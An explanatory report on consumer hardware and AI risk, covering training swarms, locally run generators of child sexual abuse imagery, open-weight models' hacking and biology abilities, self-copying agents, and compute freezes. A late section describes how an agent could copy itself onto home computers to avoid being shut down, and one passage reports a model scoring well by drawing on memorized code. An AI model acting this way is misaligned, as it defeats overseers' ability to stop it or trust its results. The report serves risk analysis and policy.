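In a 2024 essay, Long agrees that volunteers could never assemble enough chips. Folding@home's peak computing power was two orders of magnitude below what Meta planned to buy in a single year. But he argues that paying people would make a much larger scale possible. His example is Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta was buying would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. This comparison is now out of date, because by January 2026 the world's AI chips drew more than 10 gigawatts.

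He also argues that small devices are good enough. One layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits, so a gaming card can hold several. Pluralis has since confirmed that gaming cards can train part of a model this way, though the model it trained was much smaller.

Long doesn't think price is decisive, because customers will choose the best model, and a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. He expects paid swarms to outgrow any company's data centers and therefore produce the best models. In the meantime, smaller swarms could earn money by adapting open-weight models to narrow uses.

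This only works if the swarm does become larger. Kryś and colleagues expect big companies to adopt any decentralized method that helps them, and to keep their lead because they own far more chips. Epoch AI similarly argues that a company that can afford a data center has little reason to accept the lower efficiency of training over the open internet.

Paying participants also requires income, which is hard to earn if anyone can download the finished model for free. Pluralis's answer is to prevent any participant from ever holding all the parameters, so that the network can keep the model's value for those who trained it. A household that joined would own a share in the model but could not download a copy to run at home.

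## Image generators run at home and sexual abuse material

Some of the harm that consumer hardware makes possible doesn't require a frontier model or a pool of machines. The clearest case is AI-generated sexual imagery of real people who did not consent to it, including children. A single gaming PC can generate these images locally, so the company that trained the model can't see or refuse the request.

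A typical image generator starts with random noise and passes it through the same network a few dozen times, removing some of the noise each time until a picture remains. Many of these networks have only a few billion parameters. At 16 bits each, three billion parameters take up 6 GB, which fits on a common 8 GB gaming card.

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can check each request and picture, keep records, close accounts, and fix a weak safeguard for every user at once. When the generator runs at home, the computer's owner controls all of those steps. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, and offenders can fine-tune them to produce abusive imagery.

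The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity with legal permission to examine child sexual abuse material. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models that run locally as offenders' "tool of choice." Members of some dark-web forums warn one another against hosted services, fearing that a provider's records could identify them, and some forums ban people who use such services. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 specialized models on one forum, including some that imitated identified victims.

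### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes the most careful counts of AI-generated abuse imagery. Its main figures cover only pictures and videos realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | not in the published figures |

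The 2024 figure for still images comes from subtracting the other numbers from the two-year total of 15,036 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2026 figure comes from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The 40% in that headline compares half a year of 2026 with all of 2025, when the number of still images had fallen by a third. The half-year count was slightly below the count for all of 2024, so the long-run rise is less abrupt than the headline suggests.

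The increase in videos is much larger. IWF analysts think some offenders moved from still images to video after developers released several open video models in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

These numbers depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, as IWF acknowledges. They cover only images shared in places analysts could reach, so they omit any that never left the maker's computer. One offender can produce a large set of images showing the same child, so the number of images is a poor guide to the number of offenders or victims.

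AI material made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Its share of reports was smaller, at about one in 600, with 491 reports containing realistic AI material compared with 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds in the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*.

### Why the American figures mislead

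The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the American tip line where online companies report abuse material. It received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) notes that they contained no actionable information.

Amazon's reports came from scans of data it planned to use for training and did not involve AI-generated images. The company compared hashes, short codes computed from files, with those of known abuse images. It set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything, so many of the matches were false. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI," which Amazon ticked. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how newspapers and the press release for a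 Senate bill then presented the total as a flood of AI-generated imagery. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack the information to make these reports actionable.

NCMEC has since broken down most of the remaining reports. All the figures are minimums.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
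|---|---|
| Use of AI tools to alter or engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| AI connection, but too little information to say what kind | 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |

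Only about one in 200 of the original 1.5 million reports clearly concerned a user who had made or kept such images, so the 1.5 million greatly overstates the number of AI-made images in the reports. But companies also fail to label many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labeled more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the files had marked only about 11,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

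### The people in the images

Investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025, according to NCMEC. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. Other offenders use the images to blackmail children they have never met.

Image generators also harm survivors of earlier abuse. IWF analysts have found freely available models that offenders trained on photographs of a woman they call Olivia, whose abuser photographed her when she was between three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders can still produce new images of her. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded said they constantly feared being recognized by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates modern image generators, which add new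 images of survivors to those already circulating.

The IWF finds no evidence for the argument, made by some people, that fully synthetic images could reduce harm by serving offenders as a substitute for real ones. It cites a Finnish survey of 5,171 dark-web users, 37% of whom said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey gives little reason to believe the substitution theory, but it can't show that viewing caused respondents to seek contact, because they chose to take part and there was no comparison group.

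### Home machines or hosted services

*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse material, concludes that most of it, and most models specialized for it, come from open-source models. That supports the view that home hardware is the main cause but doesn't prove it, because a website can run the same downloadable model on a server and sell access to people who own only a phone. The IWF found subscription sites that let customers choose among models of particular children, and chatbot sites that generated criminal images alongside explicit conversations. Members of the public reached the chatbot sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

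Hosted services also dominate the trade in fake nude images. Websites that "undress" people in photographs receive more than 40 million visitors a month, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026). None of these visitors needs a graphics card. The figure counts visits rather than images, and many of the targets are adults. IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward after boys used such an app or passed on its pictures.

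At the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot that xAI had built into the social network X, used it to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so home hardware wasn't involved. *Yapay zekâyla çocuk istismarı içeriklerinde yüzde 40’lık artış* (2026), a news report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, notes that the platform admitted its safeguards had been deficient. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that in 11 days Grok made about 23,000 sexualized images that appeared to show children. That may be more than IWF, the best-known hotline, found from all sources in six months (6,310 images), but the figures aren't directly comparable because "sexualized" is a broader category than the legal one IWF uses. X could also restrict the feature within weeks, which no one can do to a model on a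 home computer.

No published count separates images generated on home hardware from those generated on hosted services, and the two main sources cover different parts of the problem. Companies report to NCMEC what happens on their own services, so its figures are skewed toward abuse of hosted generators. IWF's evidence about offenders' methods comes largely from forums whose members avoid hosted services.

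Local models are probably the main source of the material that committed offenders make for one another. Most people who make sexual images of classmates, colleagues and celebrities probably use hosted services, since these require no equipment or skill. Published weights are a more basic cause than home hardware, because websites would still run the open models if every gaming card disappeared. Home hardware gives offenders privacy and leaves regulators with no company they could order to stop.

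### Cleaning training data

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public list of more than five billion links to web images, which developers had used to train popular image generators, included 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside experts confirmed about a thousand of them. The nonprofit behind the list withdrew it and in August 2024 published a version without 2,236 suspect links. Large companies now scan their data as well, and Amazon's reports came from those scans.

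Cleaning training data spares survivors from having their images used in it, and may make new models worse at producing abuse material. It does not affect models that people downloaded before the cleanup. It also does not fully solve the problem for new models because, as IWF explains, a generator can combine things it learned separately to depict something that was never in its training data. A developer could leave out all sexual imagery, but someone with a home computer can add it back by fine-tuning.

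### Rules for sites that host models

Most people get their models from a few large sharing sites, so these sites are the closest thing to a point of control. Public sites hosted almost 35,000 models that imitate real people, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times, and 96% of them imitated women.

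In May 2025 one of the largest sites banned models of real people after pressure from its payment companies. Payment companies may be able to act faster than legislators, at least against sites that need income. But the ban did not delete copies people had already downloaded, and the forum with 202 specialized models was active seven months later.

Sites also have to decide which models to remove. Some are openly advertised for abuse, but others are general tools that abusers favor. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* describes determining whether a model is specialized for abuse as an open technical problem. Testing is also legally risky, because a researcher who checks whether a model can produce abuse material may commit a crime if it does. Britain plans to let designated bodies, such as the IWF, run these tests, but the IWF points out that companies would have no duty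 to test their models before release.

### Detection

Hash matching works well for images that investigators already know. A newly generated image has no match until someone finds it and adds it to the list, so companies also need software that classifies unfamiliar images, and that software makes mistakes. Both methods check images when someone uploads or sends them, so they can't detect what a person makes and keeps at home. *Position* lists tamper-resistant watermarks among the urgent unsolved problems.

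Realistic AI images also make detection harder. IWF analysts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they recognize the victim and know that the scene never happened. Police may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also describes offenders claiming that a genuine recording of abuse is an AI fake.

### Criminal law on images and tools

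Criminal law can apply directly to home users. Britain prohibits child sexual abuse images however people make them and however realistic they look. It has also made it an offence to adapt a model to produce such images or to distribute such a model, with a prison sentence of up to five years, according to Free Press Journal. The bill as IWF described it in March also covered possession of these models, which would let police who search a home computer bring charges over the model even if they find no images.

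American law is less complete. Federal prosecutors can use child-abuse laws against people who produce AI images if a real child is recognizable, and obscenity laws otherwise. No federal statute explicitly bans the models. IWF also cites a district court ruling that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, though not its production. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The 2025 Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of adults or children and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover unpublished images.

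In the European Union, an amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems for generating non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. People who offer such systems as open source aren't exempt, because the act's open-source exemption doesn't cover banned practices. But the act mostly exempts individuals who use AI for private purposes, so the ban should reach undressing apps and careless chatbot companies far more easily than it reaches an individual using a gaming PC at home.

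Prosecuting people who generate this material at home falls to national criminal law, and AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every EU member state. A proposed revision of the EU's child sexual abuse directive would require all of them to criminalize the imagery and the making or possession of models designed to produce it. As of March 2026 the EU institutions were still negotiating. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the charity IWF calls on them to act urgently and opposes any exemption for personal use, which would protect the conduct that home hardware makes hardest to detect.

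### Policing

Police have had most success against offenders who sell or share images. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation centered on a Danish man who made abuse images with AI and sold access to them on a website. Investigators could trace the users through the website and its payments. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes spread through groups on a messaging service in 2024 and affected more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Police made many arrests, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. The government then made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes.

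An offender who makes images alone and shares them with no one leaves no such trail. Police may still find the images if they search his computer for another reason, such as a complaint from a child he knows.

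## Cyber, biological and agent risks from models run at home

A small model is enough to make abusive images, but breaking into a hospital's network or producing a dangerous virus takes far more skill and could hurt many thousands of people at once. Consumer hardware adds to these larger risks only if the models that fit on it are capable enough and a home machine gives an attacker some advantage over a rented server, since open-weight models run on both.

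### What a home machine adds to a rented server

Rented servers give more people access to the strongest open models than home hardware does. A server with eight H100s costs about $24 an hour at the rental price behind nanochat's $73 training run. Its 640 GB of memory can hold GLM-5.3, a model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in August 2026 that leads open-weight models at hacking in Epoch AI's ranking. Very few households own a machine that can hold it. Home hardware mainly widens access to smaller models, which anyone with a suitable card can run for the price of the electricity.

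The bigger effect of running a model at home is on oversight, as with image generators. Even a company that only rents out servers has its customers' payment details and can shut down a machine that attacks others, though it usually doesn't see what they ask a model. Nobody can shut down a home computer this way, but an attack from one still travels over the owner's internet connection, where police may be able to trace it.

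Hosted open models often have weak oversight too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers to attack a web browser. No provider refused or intervened, including Z.ai, the model's developer. The team presented the work as a security exercise, but a real attacker could do the same.

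Renting is also the cheaper way to run many copies at once. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had several of them break into simulated company networks. Each attempt with an open DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, so $1,000 would pay for more than 300 attempts. An RTX 5090 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash generates about two million tokens a day, enough for one or two busy agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If each of the 39 million larger gaming cards ran two agents, together they would run about 4% of that number.

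### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper describes two kinds of test. In one, models get five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which range from those that need a technical background but little hacking experience to those that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. In the other, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that this attack would take an expert 20 hours.

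GLM-5.2, the June 2026 predecessor of GLM-5.3, did as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In the simulated network it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. In AISI's internal tests, open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the lag seems to have shortened.

Other evaluators have reached similar figures. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Lyptus Research made an estimate using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI published its own estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

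| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber tests | about 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

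The agreement is reassuring, but the tests have weaknesses. Most of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. AISI's test networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder, so a model that succeeds there could still fail against a well-run company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

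Models may also remember the answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) covers an evaluation in which the security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular saw the same thing in closed models, so memory may not change the lag much, but it probably makes all the scores too high. It also makes GLM-5.3's best result hard to interpret. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat two leading closed models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

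Irregular's 13 multistage attack scenarios are harder to pass from memory. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models began making similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

Anthropic's figures suggest a shorter lag for writing exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack part of the Chrome browser, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, succeeded in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights closed, so it has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but GLM-5.3 also ranked high on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview made one of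 the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on this one measure within four months.

### The Firefox study

Open-source developers publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update that contains it. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone can study the fix and work out what flaw it repairs. That used to require either a lot of an expert's time or access to a restricted frontier model. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it without help.

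The test used the six versions of the Firefox browser that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. For each version, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, using only information that was public when the version was released. It succeeded against all six versions for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, since Mozilla released all six versions after Z.ai had finished the model.

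The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on an additional unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. Attacks on Chrome, which cost about another $100,000, failed, though Ament and colleagues think that better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded. They make no claim about whether open models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

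Developing the exploit on home hardware would probably have been too slow. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so $1,000 would buy 2.2 billion. The cluster of four M5 Ultra Macs, which costs at least $45,200, generated 37 tokens per second with a model of similar size. If one token in ten were output, as Yang and colleagues assumed for coding agents, generating the output alone would take the cluster ten weeks. If one in a hundred were, it would take a week. Mozilla now releases an update every week, so many users would have the fix before the exploit was ready.

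### Which of these models fit at home

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, which take up about 377 GB at 4 bits. Among the single machines described earlier, only the $22,299 Mac Studio with 512 GB can hold it. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and needs about 160 GB. It fits on the $11,299 Mac Studio, and a gaming PC with 192 GB of ordinary memory could run it by offloading.

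Anthropic also tested the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Given public information about two known flaws, the model turned them into a working attack on Chrome. This took eight hours of computing, which cost about $20, and 20 minutes of human attention, Kumari reports. It is the clearest published case of skilled hacking by a model that fits on one expensive home machine. The task was easier than the Firefox test, however, because the model was told which flaws to attack.

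jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a blog post, gives a speed of about 20 tokens per second for Flash on a card that costs roughly $6,000. It argues that just about anyone with some savings could run the model day and night. Most households would not spend that much on a graphics card, but a criminal gang easily could.

None of the open models named in these tests fits entirely on an ordinary gaming card. Models that do fit seem to trail the best open models by about six months in general ability. If the same is true in hacking, they are about a year behind the frontier. Lyptus Research found that the best closed models of February 2026 could handle hacking tasks that take a person about three hours, and that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With a one-year lag, that trend implies that a model on a gaming card in late 2026 could handle tasks of about two hours. Small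 models may do worse on long attacks, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows, but this would need testing.

### Biology

Making a biological weapon, unlike hacking, requires a laboratory, materials and manual skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that they outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Such advice could help a novice, but it may not be enough to make a weapon.

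The most direct evidence is a randomized trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. 77 of the novices could use AI models, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the main sequence of tasks, and five in the internet group did.

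The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference on any task was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

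The trial can't rule out a large benefit, because so few people finished the sequence that even a doubling, from five people to ten, could have been chance. It also doesn't show how much a model would help people with laboratory training, who start from a much better position and might gain more or less from its advice. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and no one seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

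If models run at home trail the best hosted models by about a year in biology, as they do in general, a gaming card in late 2026 can run models roughly as capable as those the trial's participants used in mid-2025. The trial would then suggest that such a model gives a novice modest help at most. However, the participants used hosted services, and nobody has repeated the experiment with models running on the novices' own machines.

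For biological risks, running a downloaded model at home instead of on a rented server mainly adds privacy. A company that hosts a closed model can block dangerous questions, but a downloaded model has no such block in either place, and fine-tuning can remove the model's own refusals.

### Agents that copy themselves

An AI agent that could copy itself onto new machines would be hard to shut down, because deleting one copy would leave the others running. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the separate abilities an agent would need to do this. These abilities include getting money and computers, obtaining a copy of its own parameters, installing itself elsewhere and continuing to run.

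The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. It struggled with cloud companies' identity checks and with setups that had to last. AISI concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of copying themselves but were improving fast. The tests cover each ability separately in a controlled setting, so a model could pass many of them and still fail to copy itself. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, and the best models that run at home have probably overtaken it in general ability.

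An agent running on an open-weight model could copy itself without stealing the parameters, since anyone can download them. Home computers would still be poor hosts. A 27-billion-parameter model needs a card with at least 16 GB of memory, and the owner would probably notice games slowing down. Many PCs are also off for much of the day. Larger models don't fit, and dividing one among many homes would make it very slow, as the Petals project found. A strong agent would work far better on rented servers, though it would need money and an account that the provider could close. Home computers would suit a weaker agent that mainly had to keep running, because no single company could switch them all off.

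### The head start for defenders

Pilz and colleagues want governments to build defenses in the months before a dangerous ability spreads. AISI makes a similar argument about cyberattacks, and there is evidence that early access to AI models helps defenders. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, when it had access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

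Mediafax also cites a comparison of 13 large American firms that had early access to Mythos with 267 Chinese technology firms that didn't. The American firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or 36 more per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so part of the gain may come from the kind of firm it chose.

The head start is useful only if repairs reach users before open models catch up. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026) found a median wait of 19 days between a published fix and its release for the Firefox flaws it studied. The study used Firefox as close to the best case because the browser updates itself. Business software typically takes weeks or months. A six-month lead is long enough for a browser but may be too short for a hospital with old equipment, and some devices never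 receive updates.

Every published fix also gives attackers a clue, as the Firefox study showed, so repairing more flaws gives them more clues. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Mozilla already keeps some of its tests secret until users have the update. According to Thomas's French news report, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, Mozilla now plans to release certain fixes at different times, so that attackers see fewer clues at once to flaws that can be exploited together.

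Developers of open models can lengthen the head start by delaying a release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks is shorter than Firefox's median wait of 19 days, so a longer delay would have helped even the makers of fast-updating software.

In late October 2026, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October," prompted Lambert (2026) to reconsider his view of the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He expects the number of reported flaws to keep rising for a long time, but he also sees the strain on response teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing the internet's software. Open models can help with these repairs because a small company that can't get early access to a closed model can test its own systems with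 a downloaded one. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, says their low price also helps.

Models that run on gaming cards are further behind the frontier than models that run on rented servers, so defenders have perhaps a year before a frontier ability reaches home hardware. The extra months help only against people who can't or won't rent a server. Serious criminals have strong reasons to rent, so against them defenders have only four to seven months by most estimates.

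The main objection to relying on a head start is that some attacks have no quick defense. A programmer can fix a software flaw in days, and the fix costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine against a new virus takes much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines came into use almost a year after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record. Six months of warning would help against an engineered virus mainly if governments used it for measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, stocks of protective equipment and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Those checks work the same way whether the buyer got advice from a model in a data center or one on a gaming card.

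## Whether home hardware could keep AI progress going in a data-center freeze

A freeze on data centers would give defenders more time if it stopped frontier models from improving. Under the floor claim, the models would keep improving because the work would move to computers that the freeze didn't cover. How much of that work home computers could take over depends on what the freeze covers.

### What different freezes would stop

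A halt to construction would leave every existing data center running. Running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 11 days. Companies could also replace the chips in existing data centers with newer ones that do more arithmetic per watt.

A halt to grid connections, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, restricts companies even less, because they can generate their own electricity or build somewhere else. Under either halt, home cards would add little to the computing power companies already had. Paying gamers might attract 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of the 50 million that data centers may hold by the end of 2026.

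Consumer hardware would become a main resource for AI development only under a freeze that halted large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes two ways to impose such a halt. A FLOP cap would limit how much computation a developer could use, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month, which four RTX 4090s running around the clock would use up. A hardware cap would limit the chips a developer could own, for example to 5,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is equivalent to five H100s or 15 RTX 4090s. A company under either cap would lose most of its advantage over a hobbyist. Anyone who wanted to exceed the cap would need machines that inspectors don't monitor, and many of those are in homes.

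AI progress comes from larger training runs, better algorithms and better use of existing models. Home hardware is weakest at larger runs. The largest training run completed over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4's training, and its participants used data-center chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to training computation. This is a statistical association, but it implies that halting large runs would remove the main source of performance differences between frontier models.

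### The experiments behind published methods

Algorithmic progress is harder to stop. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as reducing the training computation needed for a given ability, through better algorithms or better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that this computation fell by a factor of three a year between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from the falling cost of running open models. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the first measures training and the second inference. If training methods kept improving threefold a year during a freeze, the effect would be the same as making every home researcher's graphics card three times as fast each year.

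Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so progress on home hardware would depend partly on how much computation those experiments need. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He listed 36 methods used to train two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation behind each from the paper that introduced it. He found that about half would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s.

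The second figure holds up, although the data behind it are incomplete. Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the 36 methods, and 14 of those 23 used eight H100s or less. Most of the 13 methods with unknown hardware took a great deal of computation, so the true share is probably between 40% and 60%.

Fewer methods fit on a gaming card. This table counts them from Barnett's data, assuming that an RTX 4090 sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

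| Limit | Methods that fit |
|---|---|
| Computation used to train GPT-2 | about half of 36 |
| Eight H100s | 14 of the 23 with known hardware |
| One RTX 4090 for a year | 14 of the 27 that used a measurable amount of computation |
| One RTX 4090 for a month | 6 of the same 27 |

The six include some of the most important methods, such as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. In about five days, a single RTX 4090 could redo every experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. The other nine methods used almost no computation, but at least seven of them needed many chips at once because they divide a model or its training among the chips of a cluster.

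Recent methods took much more computation to develop. Of the eight from 2024, seven took at least 6 × 10²² FLOP each, which is about 20 years of computing on one gaming card. Barnett found that the computation used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical method of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop.

These figures show how much computing power researchers used, which may be far from how much they needed. Barnett left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so developing each method took more computing power than the figures show. But the researchers mostly worked at companies with plenty of chips and had little reason to use them sparingly. In a freeze, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress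 dramatically and should be combined with other measures, such as laws. Some treaty proposals therefore restrict research as well as hardware.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

A method discovered on a small computer may also bring smaller gains there than on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. It measured how much each improvement reduced the computation needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. Earlier work had estimated a total reduction of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but the small runs accounted for less than 100-fold.

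Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that a few improvements become more valuable as training runs get larger. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the computation to reach a low level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the size of notable runs in 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage. For runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of 2023, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain from all the improvements they considered. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more text.

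Despite these results, a home researcher can get most of the Transformer's benefit. The small runs with gains below 100-fold used about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes a gaming card ten seconds. In a month, the card supplies about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than notable runs used in 2017. But a home researcher can't easily find the next improvement of this kind, because a method that is slightly worse than its rivals in a small run might be far better in a large one, and nobody with a single card would see that.

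Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for training runs that grew as they actually did, and 155-fold for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about three hours on a gaming card. These estimates use an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. The gain for fixed-size runs was about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for growing runs, and nearly all of it came from the Transformer. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that the case for also restricting research is weaker.

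Reinforcement learning, the method behind most recent gains in reasoning, may depend on scale too, because weak models more often fail every attempt at a problem and so learn nothing from it. Forethought calls the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive.

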